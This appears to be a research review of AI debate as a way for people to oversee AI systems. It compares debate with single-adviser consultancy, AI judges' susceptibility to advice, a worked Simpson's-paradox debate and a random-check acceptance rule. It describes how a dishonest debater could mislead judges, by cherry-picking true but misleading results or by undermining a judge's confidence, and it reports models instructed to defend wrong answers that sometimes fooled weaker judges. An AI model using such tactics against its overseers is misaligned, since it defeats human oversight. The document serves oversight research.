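The consultant was a single copy of the same model. In two other conditions, judges read a debate and answered again, then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. The table gives their answers before that discussion. The last three columns are counts of judges, calculated from the published percentages.

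| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | Judges | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 80 | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 92 | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 127 | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 105 | 18 | 14 |

The improvement in the main debate condition was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests), but the other three changes were not.

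Having an opponent mainly helped judges who were already right keep their answers. In the main debate condition, 4 of the 38 judges who started out right gave up the right answer (11%), compared with 18 of 41 in the consultancy condition (44%). Debate was not better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Of the judges who started out wrong, 19 of 54 changed to the right answer in debate (35%), compared with 16 of 39 in consultancy (41%).

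An honest debater would most need to persuade the judges who hold the false general belief. Their accuracy more than doubled in the main debate condition, from 20% to 44%, but more than half of them still chose the false statement in every condition.

### How much of the gain was luck

The debate judges started about 10 points below the consultancy judges, so some of the 16-point gain could be regression to the mean. A group that scores unusually low by bad luck tends to score closer to average the next time, even if nothing has helped it.

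The number of judges who changed their answer gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement was regression to the mean. In the main debate condition, 23 of 92 judges, or a quarter, changed their answer. If the arguments had not helped judges find the truth, right and wrong judges would have switched at the same rate. About 13.5 of the 54 wrong judges and 9.5 of the 38 right ones would have switched, for a net gain of 4 judges, or about 4 points. The actual net gain was 15 judges, or about 16 points, so regression to the mean explains perhaps a quarter of the improvement. Even if every judge had tossed a coin for the second answer, the expected gain would have been only about 9 points.

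The two discussion conditions started near 50%, so regression to the mean should have affected them less, and they gained less (11 and 4 points). Across all 324 judges who read a debate and answered the same question twice, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is probably a better estimate of these debates' effect than 16 points.

The comparison with consultancy is weaker than the headline figures suggest. The final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% do not differ significantly (two-proportion test, z about 1.2). The two changes in score differ more clearly (z about 2.1, uncorrected for multiple tests), but that comparison depends partly on the debate judges' low starting score. The debate judges also earned more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48, and may have tried harder.

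Every judge answered before the debate, so the experiment does not show how answering first affected their performance. Judges who read the debate without answering first might have done better or worse.

### Related questions and groups of judges

Another 89 judges read a debate about one specific question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which is not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carried over to the new question, because these judges were about as accurate as those who answered the original question. But judges who got a new question could be anywhere from 13 percentage points less accurate to 15 points more accurate than the others, so the result is also compatible with almost no benefit carrying over.

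The researchers also put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. But groups in which most judges held the false general belief reached only 41.7% with a simple majority.

Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Among judges who talked to other people for three to ten minutes, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

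### Judges with opposed views about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, which more people feel strongly about than black holes or nuclear fusion. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges: 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. The judges first rated each claim true or false and gave their confidence. They then either read a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioned a single copy, writing comments or questions after each of three rounds, and gave a final answer.

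Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views and sceptics each gained about 7 points from debate. But mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while sceptics were only 5 points more accurate, and that 5-point gap could be due to chance.

The judges' general views made little difference to their accuracy before the debates, when mainstream judges were right about 64% of the claims and sceptics about 62%. Many claims were too specific to judge from a general attitude, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. The experiment therefore included judges who disagreed about the pandemic, but it was not a strong test of judges whose beliefs led them to the wrong answer.

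The order of the sessions is also a problem. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their first answers were hardly more accurate than in the consultancy sessions, so they did not know much more, but careful readers may learn more from any set of arguments.

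The results for individual answers resemble those of Carro and colleagues. When the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, 75% of judges changed to the right answer, but when the consultant was wrong and the judge was right, 51% gave up the right answer. Debate corrected wrong answers about as well as consultancy, but judges abandoned right answers in 12% to 20% of cases, depending on how confident they had been, compared with 27% to 41% with consultancy.

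This would discourage an honest debater facing a mistaken judge. An adviser who is right does well alone, and an opponent makes it harder to correct the judge. Debate is still useful because nobody knows in advance which adviser is right.

### Confident judges changed less

In laboratory experiments, people are more likely to correct their confident errors than their hesitant ones. Carro and colleagues found the opposite tendency in debate judges. They split the judges by confidence in three ways, and each time the less confident judges gained about 4 to 5 points more, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

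The pattern in the COVID-19 debates was steeper:

| Confidence in the first answer | Wrong answers corrected after debate | Wrong answers corrected after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

Rahman and colleagues' significance tests for these figures compare debate with consultancy at each level of confidence, and none of the differences is significant. These tests do not assess whether the decline from 61.5% to 33.3% could be due to chance.

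Participants in the laboratory experiments see the correct answer and later have to recall it, whereas a debate judge sees two answers that are each claimed to be correct and has to choose between them. A confident judge can side with the debater who agrees with them, and if that debater is wrong, nothing in the debate shows it. If this explanation is right, giving judges a result they could check would make confident judges easier to correct, but neither experiment did this.

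Confidence was more informative after the debate. Judges in the main debate condition and the discussion with other people gave the right answer about 61% of the time. Among the 28% of judges who were at least 85% confident, 75% were right.

### Debaters who do not know the judge's answer

Teachers collect predictions partly to find out which wrong idea to address. The debaters in the 2026 experiment could not do this, because Carro and colleagues used the judge's first answer only as a measurement and did not tell the debaters what the judge believed. A debater did not know whether the judge already agreed or had never heard of Concorde.

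The judges' specific answers matched their general beliefs about 67% of the time, so a debater who knew only a judge's verdict and inferred the general belief from it would have been wrong for about one judge in three. It might then have used its 300 words to convince a judge that supersonic aircraft exist when the judge already knew that.

Rahman and colleagues gave each AI judge, a copy of GPT-4o, a description of a person to imitate, including the person's age, politics and views on COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters saw this description and 77.3% when they did not. When the debaters saw it, the dishonest one could use it too. A profile also gives the debaters less information than a recorded prediction about one result, and they had no result to show.

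A debater that knows the judge's opinions might also agree with them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), debaters did this on subjective questions. But the researchers had invented the judge's opinions and told the actual judge, another AI model, to be objective, so the experiment does not show how hard it is to persuade a judge who really holds such opinions.

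### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges. Without help, these models chose the right statement about 85% to 93% of the time, which left few mistakes to correct, so in some runs the researchers told each model to answer as someone who held the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | No belief assigned | False belief assigned |
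|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

With no assigned belief, only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. With a false belief, GPT-5.2 did much worse after the debate, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which could be due to chance. In a consultancy, where the judge hears one adviser instead of two debaters, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% with the same kind of false belief, but fell from 92% to 75% with a true one. It tended to follow a single adviser, but to keep its assigned belief when two debaters disagreed.

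These results provide little evidence about whether AI judges can overcome a misconception. Before the final verdict, the researchers showed the model its earlier answer and told it to take that answer into account and not to use its general knowledge. They allowed it to change its mind if the debate contained strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model that kept the false answer may simply have been following instructions.

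Smaller models' answers depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. A model this sensitive to order is a poor judge whether or not it commits to an answer first.

### Models that see their own earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing its own earlier answer affects a model. The model first chose between two latitudes for a city. It then saw either its earlier answer or "xx" in its place, and read what another model had supposedly answered. The researchers invented this adviser and told the model the adviser's accuracy, which varied from 50% to 100%.

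The researchers could not run this experiment on people, who would remember their first answer. The model had no record of its first answer apart from the text it was given. The researchers still knew how confident the model had been, because they could see the probability it had given to each option.

Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% with the earlier answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Seeing the earlier answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it provided no new evidence.

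The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine the two, the model should now be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

or 63% sure, and should keep its answer. On average, Gemma's confidence fell by 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows when its own answer was hidden. If that ratio applied here, its confidence would drop by about 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, the model's confidence rose by almost exactly the right amount.

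Advice influenced Gemma even when the adviser was right only half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance. When the earlier answer was hidden, Gemma usually switched to this adviser's answer unless it had been at least 77% confident in its own.

This is the reverse of the human experiments with dots and numbers, in which people gave too little weight to evidence against a choice they had just made. An AI judge that couldn't see its earlier answer would be easier to correct, but also easier to mislead, because a dishonest debater can disagree as readily as an honest one. Other models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, behaved similarly, although one small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

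Advice is an opinion, whereas a calculator's output or a failed test case is a result, so these figures do not show how a model would react to a result that contradicted it. One control experiment comes closer. The researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer. It did not just copy the answer recorded under its name, at least on a question it could easily check. A debate judge would need to correct wrong answers using results it could not have produced by itself, and the AI judges that Elasky and colleagues studied often summarized an objection instead of checking it.

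### Prediction failure in a person and in a model

A model's recorded prediction can fail as easily as a person's, but the consequences may be different.

People who write down a prediction also hold it in memory. When it turns out to be wrong, they may be surprised, look for an excuse, or misremember it as closer to the truth. Surprise also seems to help some people remember the correct answer. A model's prediction is text that experimenters can hide or replace. They can also measure how unlikely the model rated the actual result. This is more precise than judging a student's surprise from pupil size, but it does not show that the mismatch changes how the model treats the result.

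A person can also leave the debate with a changed belief, but a debate does not change a model unless its developers later train it on the outcome. The model will therefore start the next debate on the same question with the same mistake. This hardly matters if the judge only has to decide one question. A model can revise its belief only in the sense of answering related questions correctly while the debate is still in its context. When Carro and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, the accuracy of copies with an assigned false belief fell from 14.7% before the debate to 5.6% on a related question after it.

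Assigning beliefs to the model causes another difficulty. If researchers instruct a model to believe that supersonic aircraft have never existed and then show it proof that they have, the failed prediction comes from the role it was told to play. The model would probably have answered correctly without the instruction. To learn how a model responds when its own expectation fails, researchers need questions that it gets wrong without being told what to believe, as happened with some of the latitude questions.

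A model's prediction is easy to hide from it, which could also be useful. A human judge who writes down a prediction cannot then forget it, so writing it down both informs the honest debater and makes the judge more attached to the answer. With an AI judge, whoever runs the debate could separate these effects by recording the prediction, passing it to both debaters, and hiding it from the judge until the result appears. The honest debater would know which mistake to address, and the judge would not become more confident just by rereading its own answer. The judge would then be in the position of Gemma with its answer hidden, and would need to see the result before the opponent's objections to it.

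## One debate worked through: prediction, check and reply

A puzzle about kidney stones can show the whole procedure in one short debate, because the judge can check the surprising result by adding up four pairs of numbers. Between 1972 and 1985, a group of London hospitals gave 350 patients open surgery (treatment A) and another 350 keyhole surgery (treatment B), in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small cut with a telescopic instrument. Charig and three colleagues published the results in 1986, and Julious and Mullee reanalysed them in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (1994). The table shows how many treatments succeeded.

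| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A did better with small stones and with large ones, but B did better when all patients were counted together. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), such cases pose no problem for mathematics but surprise many people.

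### The turns

Suppose two debaters argue about this question: if A has a higher success rate than B for small stones and for large stones, can B still have a higher rate over all patients? The honest debater defends "yes". The debate could go like this:

1. The honest debater asks the judge to write down an answer and a reason. The request says that every patient has either a small or a large stone, and that the overall rate is the number of successes divided by the number of patients.
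2. The judge writes "no", because a treatment that wins in both groups must win overall.
3. The dishonest debater agrees with the judge and accepts the definition of the overall rate.
4. The honest debater gives the counts for small and large stones, but not the totals. The judge checks that A has the higher rate in each group, then adds up the successes and finds 273 for A and 289 for B, each out of 350.
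5. The dishonest debater replies.
6. The judge writes down why the prediction failed, and the honest debater corrects the explanation if necessary.
7. The judge answers a related question.

A judge who answers "yes" in the second step has no misconception to correct, and the honest debater can save the words.

The dishonest debater's best reply is to average each treatment's two percentages instead of adding up the patients. The arithmetic is correct. A's 93 and 73 average 83, and B's 87 and 69 average 78, so A comes out ahead and the prediction seems to have been right. But B treated 270 small stones and only 80 large ones, so averaging its percentages gives each patient with a large stone more than three times the weight of a patient with a small one. The judge can reject this reply by going back to the definition that both sides accepted.

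The dishonest debater could instead say that the counts are unreliable, but the question is whether such a reversal can happen, and invented patients are enough to show that it can. Suppose A cures the only patient with a small stone and one of four with large stones, while B cures three of four with small stones and fails with the only large one. A has the higher cure rate for both small stones (100% to 75%) and large stones (25% to 0%), but overall it cures two of five patients and B cures three of five. The dishonest debater could also say that reversals are rare, which may be true but does not answer the question.

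### The judge's explanation

A judge who gets this far has seen that the prediction was wrong, but may not know why. The reason is that the two treatments had different patients. According to *Confounding*, an online essay about the study, doctors tried to avoid open surgery, with its risk of complications, except for very large stones. About 75% of A's patients had large stones, compared with 23% of B's. The overall rate for each treatment is an average of its two group rates, weighted by how many patients were in each group:

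A: 0.25 × 93 + 0.75 × 73 = 78

B: 0.77 × 87 + 0.23 × 69 = 83

Large stones are harder to treat. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* points out that, over both treatments, 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones were treated successfully, a difference of 16 points. The treatments' overall rates differ by only 5 points, so a large enough difference in the mix of patients can hide A's advantage. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the same two ingredients for the paradox in general: an overlooked variable and its uneven distribution between the groups.

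The related question in the last step could be whether B can still win overall if exactly half of each treatment's patients have small stones. It can't. If w is the share of small stones in both groups, then

A's lead overall = w × (A's lead for small stones) + (1 − w) × (A's lead for large stones)

Both leads are positive, so their total is positive too. A judge who says "no" for this reason has understood the example, but one who now says "yes" may have learned only to distrust intuitions about percentages, and would be easier to mislead in the next debate.

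### The same totals as evidence for a wrong answer

Now suppose the question is which treatment gives a new patient the better chance of success, and the dishonest debater defends B using the same procedure. A judge who expects major surgery to work better predicts that A had the higher success rate, then finds in the published study that the overall rates were 78% for A and 83% for B. The judge's prediction was wrong, and the judge has confirmed the numbers without having to trust either debater, but they support the wrong answer.

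The honest debater has to reply with the counts by stone size. The new patient's stone is either small or large, and A did better in both cases. To compare the treatments fairly, one can estimate how each would have done on all 357 small stones and 343 large ones in the study. A's rate becomes 83% and B's 78%, almost exactly the reverse of the raw totals. *Causal Confirmation Measures* makes the same adjustment and also concludes that A is better.

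This reply is harder to check than the claim it answers. The judge can read the totals at a glance, but has to understand why adjusting for stone size makes the comparison fairer. Medical readers may find such adjustments difficult too. Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, replied to the reanalysis of his data in a letter headed "Multiple regression would confound the clinicians". Multiple regression adjusts for several variables at once.

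The dishonest debater can also reply that the groups may differ in more than stone size. *Confounding* gives the example of whether an experienced surgeon was available, which could affect both the choice of treatment and the result. If the researchers had recorded this, the conclusion might have reversed again, and the essay says there is no way to know. Assigning treatments at random would remove the doubt, but a judge can't run a clinical trial during a debate.

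The differences between the treatments could also be due to chance. The test for two proportions, which the Harvard demonstration results also needed, gives a z of about 1.6 for A's lead on small stones, 0.7 for its lead on large stones and 1.5 for B's lead overall. None reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. This doesn't affect whether a reversal can happen, which the judge can check by adding up the counts. But it does mean that even the right reading of the study gives A only a modest advantage for the new patient.

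The old counts also leave out much of what a doctor would consider. *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery for surgical treatment of patients* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of staghorn stones, which are large and branching. Open surgery cleared more patients of stones immediately. But the final clearance rates did not differ significantly and keyhole surgery caused fewer complications, so a real patient might reasonably choose B.

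### What one result can settle

The same study settles one question but is misleading on the other because the two questions involve different kinds of claim.

| Kind of claim | Kidney-stone example | What one confirmed result does |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | B can win overall after losing in both groups | A single example proves it |
| This never happens | A treatment that wins in both groups always wins overall | A single counterexample refutes it |
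| This usually happens | Overall rates usually agree with the group rates | One case says little; the judge needs a fair sample |
| This is the better choice | A new patient should get B | The result is one piece of evidence among several |

When a debate is about whether something can ever happen, a dishonest debater can't use a genuine result against the truth, because nobody can show the judge a genuine example of something that never happens. But there can be genuine results on both sides of a claim about what usually happens or what is better, so the judge has to ask how the debater found the result presented.

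This protection makes the honest debater's task harder when the true answer is that something never happens, because no single result can prove that. The honest debater then needs a proof, or has to challenge the opponent to produce an example, as with the bounty hunters. The procedure therefore works much better for refuting a false "never" than for defending a true one.

Debaters may be able to turn a broader question into one of this kind. In the prime-counting debate, the dispute about a total depended on whether 91 is prime. For the new patient, the honest debater could ask the judge to predict whether the totals would ever favour the worse treatment, then show that they can. This removes the judge's reason for trusting the totals but does not show which treatment is better.

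### Who chooses the check

A debater who can look at many results before showing one has a good chance of finding a misleading one. Suppose a claim is false, but each possible check has a 5% chance of supporting it anyway. If someone picks one check at random, the judge is misled 5% of the time. If the debater can run 20 independent checks in private and show the best, the chance that at least one supports the false claim is

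1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. The debater has not faked anything, and the judge can confirm the result.

A judge who doesn't know about the other 19 checks will give the result far too much weight. Suppose a true claim passes each check 90% of the time. A pass on a randomly chosen check is 18 times as likely if the claim is true, so it should make an undecided judge 95% sure of the claim. In a search through 20 checks, at least one would almost certainly pass if the claim were true, and at least one would pass 64% of the time if it were false. A judge who knew about the search should be only about 61% sure.

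Asking the judge to predict the result does not help, because the debater has already chosen which result the judge will predict. It could even hurt if the surprise makes the misleading result more convincing.

The alternatives are to choose the check at random or let the opponent choose it. An opponent who knows where a claim fails can send the judge there, so one check may be enough. Letting the opponent choose works well for claims that something holds in every case, since a true one passes any check the opponent picks. It works less well for a claim like "B is better", because a dishonest opponent can search for an unfavourable result as easily as a dishonest proposer can search for a favourable one. It fails when the honest opponent knows that a long argument is wrong but can't find the mistake.

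### How many random checks are enough

Random checks don't depend on an opponent's knowledge, but a judge may need a lot of them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out how many are needed when one AI system defends a claim and a person checks parts of it. There is no second debater, so this is closer to consultancy than to debate.

The person keeps a running score, which starts at 1. A failed check ends the review and the person rejects the claim. After a passed check, the person divides the score by the highest chance that a false claim would have passed:

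chance of a false pass = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly, and c is the lowest chance that the person does it correctly. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. If each check would catch a false claim half the time and the person never makes mistakes, the score doubles with every pass (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), so the person accepts after five passes.

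The rule works because a false claim's score doesn't rise on average. In this example, the score doubles half the time, and the other half it falls to 0 and the review ends, so the average stays at 1. Similarly, a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 dollars. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds however the AI system changes its answers, even if the person looks at the score to decide when to stop.

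The same rule gives the number of passes needed for other claims. The table assumes a 5% risk and a new random choice of case for each check. The last column shows the probability that a true claim survives the review if the AI system always answers adequately and every mistake the person makes causes the check to fail.

| Where the claim is false | Passes needed, perfect checking | Passes needed, 90% correct checking | Chance a true claim survives, 90% correct checking |
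|---|---|---|---|
| Half its cases | 5 | 6 | 53% |
| 1 case in 20 | 59 | 66 | 0.1% |
| 1 case in 100 | 299 | 332 | Almost 0 |

A judge can realistically do 5 checks in a debate but not 59. To test for an error in 1 case in 20, a person who does 99% of checks correctly would need 60 passes. They would have only about a 55% chance of doing all 60 checks without a mistake, and a mistake could make a true claim fail. More checks protect the judge against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail.

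Some claims are of the easier kind even if the mistake in them is tiny. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the person multiplies both the proposed answer and the original tables by the same random list of zeros and ones, and compares the results. If the answer is wrong anywhere, this exposes it at least half the time. The random test is much more useful than checking one entry at a time because it spreads a small mistake.

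Their other example, a conference schedule, has no such shortcut. An AI system claims that a schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer has 100 requirements to check, such as keeping a speaker's two sessions from overlapping. If one requirement fails, a random check finds it 1 time in 100, so the organizer needs the 332 passes in the table. If the organizer picks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up suspicious entries, the number rises to 1,663, because the follow-up questions have no guaranteed chance of finding a conflict. Checking all 100 requirements once would settle the matter sooner, if nobody made a mistake.

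The organizer also has to write the list before the AI system can influence it. A question like "which treatment is better?" has no obvious list of cases to draw from, and a debater who writes the list can leave out the comparison by stone size.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a weaker AI model questioned a stronger one, but without set checks or a threshold. They did not test their rule on people. When they told the stronger model to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, it fooled the weaker one 6% of the time, and 9% when they also told it that it was facing a smaller model. On 513 harder exam questions, with no instruction to deceive, the same weaker model accepted 32% of the stronger model's wrong first answers but only 25% of the right ones. The weaker model can therefore accept an answer that has not passed any real check.

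### The case for and against the procedure

The best argument for the procedure is that it gives the judge a way to decide when both sides sound equally good. Carro and colleagues found that arguments alone often fail to change a judge's false belief, and an honest debater who has only arguments must be more persuasive than the opponent. In the kidney-stone debate, the judge does the addition and can see that 289 is larger than 273, whatever the dishonest debater says.

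The prediction probably adds less than the result, because predicting had only a small and uncertain benefit in the Harvard demonstrations. But the honest debater can see from the reason the judge wrote down in the second step that it should discuss the mix of patients rather than surgery.

The most serious objection is that few questions are easy to check. The question about whether B could win overall was chosen because it is. Settling a question about a medical treatment may take a trial lasting years. People supervising AI systems most need help with questions that are hard to check. On such questions, a debater may offer a result that is easy to confirm but only loosely connected to the answer, as the totals were for the new patient.

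A judge can also misread an available result. A judge who averages the percentages finds that A wins by 83 to 78 and takes this as proof that the prediction was right. If the debate moves on without correcting this, the honest debater has reinforced the mistake. Asking the judge to write down the result before either debater comments would expose the error, as it would for students watching falling objects.

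Getting a puzzle wrong may also make a judge doubt their sound reasoning about other things. A dishonest debater could open with the kidney-stone puzzle in a debate about another study where both treatments had the same mix of patients. After the judge gets the puzzle wrong, the debater says that simple comparisons can't be trusted and offers a false conclusion instead. The 2019 experiment with false feedback suggests that this tactic could work. A sensible rule would allow only predictions about the claim in dispute.

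Finally, the procedure takes time. The classroom version of Socrates' lesson took 40 minutes. In the debate, the honest debater's messages would probably fit into the 300 words that Carro and colleagues allowed, but the judge also has to write a prediction, check the counts, explain the result and answer another question. If this adds five minutes to each debate, a thousand debates would take judges about 83 more hours.

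### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to record a judge's prediction and then let the judge check a result in the same debate. The closest, by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, recorded an answer first but gave the judge nothing to check.

*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) describes a related lesson that used prediction without debate. People training as tutors read about a situation, such as a student making a mistake in mathematics, then predicted the best response and explained their choice. They then saw research-based recommendations and explained those. Some could also ask an AI model for feedback. Nobody argued for a wrong response, and the trainees had to take the recommendations on trust.

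To separate the effects of predicting and checking, researchers could assign judges at random to four versions of the same debate:

| | No result to check | Result the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Arguments only | Arguments and a result |
| Prediction | Arguments, after the judge predicts | The full procedure |

In the versions without a result to check, the debaters would describe the result in words. Judges who do not predict should spend the same time on the question, for example by saying afterwards what they would have expected, as in Brod's experiments. Otherwise, any apparent benefit of predicting could come from thinking for longer.

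The researchers could not ask these judges for their beliefs beforehand, because answering would be a commitment. They would have to choose questions that most people get wrong, test those questions on a separate group and rely on random assignment to make the four groups similar. Each judge should see only one debate, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, because a judge who gets one surprising question wrong will be more careful with the next.

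In half of the debates, the dishonest debater should use the procedure, looking for a true result that supports the false answer. If only honest debaters used it, a method that makes every debater more persuasive would seem to make judges more accurate. Suppose that judges are right 58% of the time without the procedure, 68% when the honest debater uses it and 50% when the dishonest one does. If each is equally likely to use it, judges are right 59% of the time, a gain of only one percentage point. Researchers could also vary whether the debater, the opponent or a random draw chooses the result.

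Such an experiment would need many more judges than earlier ones. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 58% to 68%, n is about 360 judges per group. The four versions would then need about 1,440 judges, and twice that with dishonest users. To show that predicting and checking together help more than the sum of their separate effects, each group would have to be about twice as large if the extra benefit were 10 points.

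Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 judges in all to detect medium-sized effects. Their main debate condition had 92 judges. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably reveal a difference of about 20 points, but it would probably miss a benefit from predicting as small as the one in the Harvard demonstrations.

Besides recording the verdict, researchers should ask judges a related question, as in the last step of the kidney-stone debate, and record whether they read the result correctly. If judges saw a checkable result and still gave the wrong verdict, these records would show whether they had misread the result, failed to connect it to the question or followed the opponent's explanation of it.
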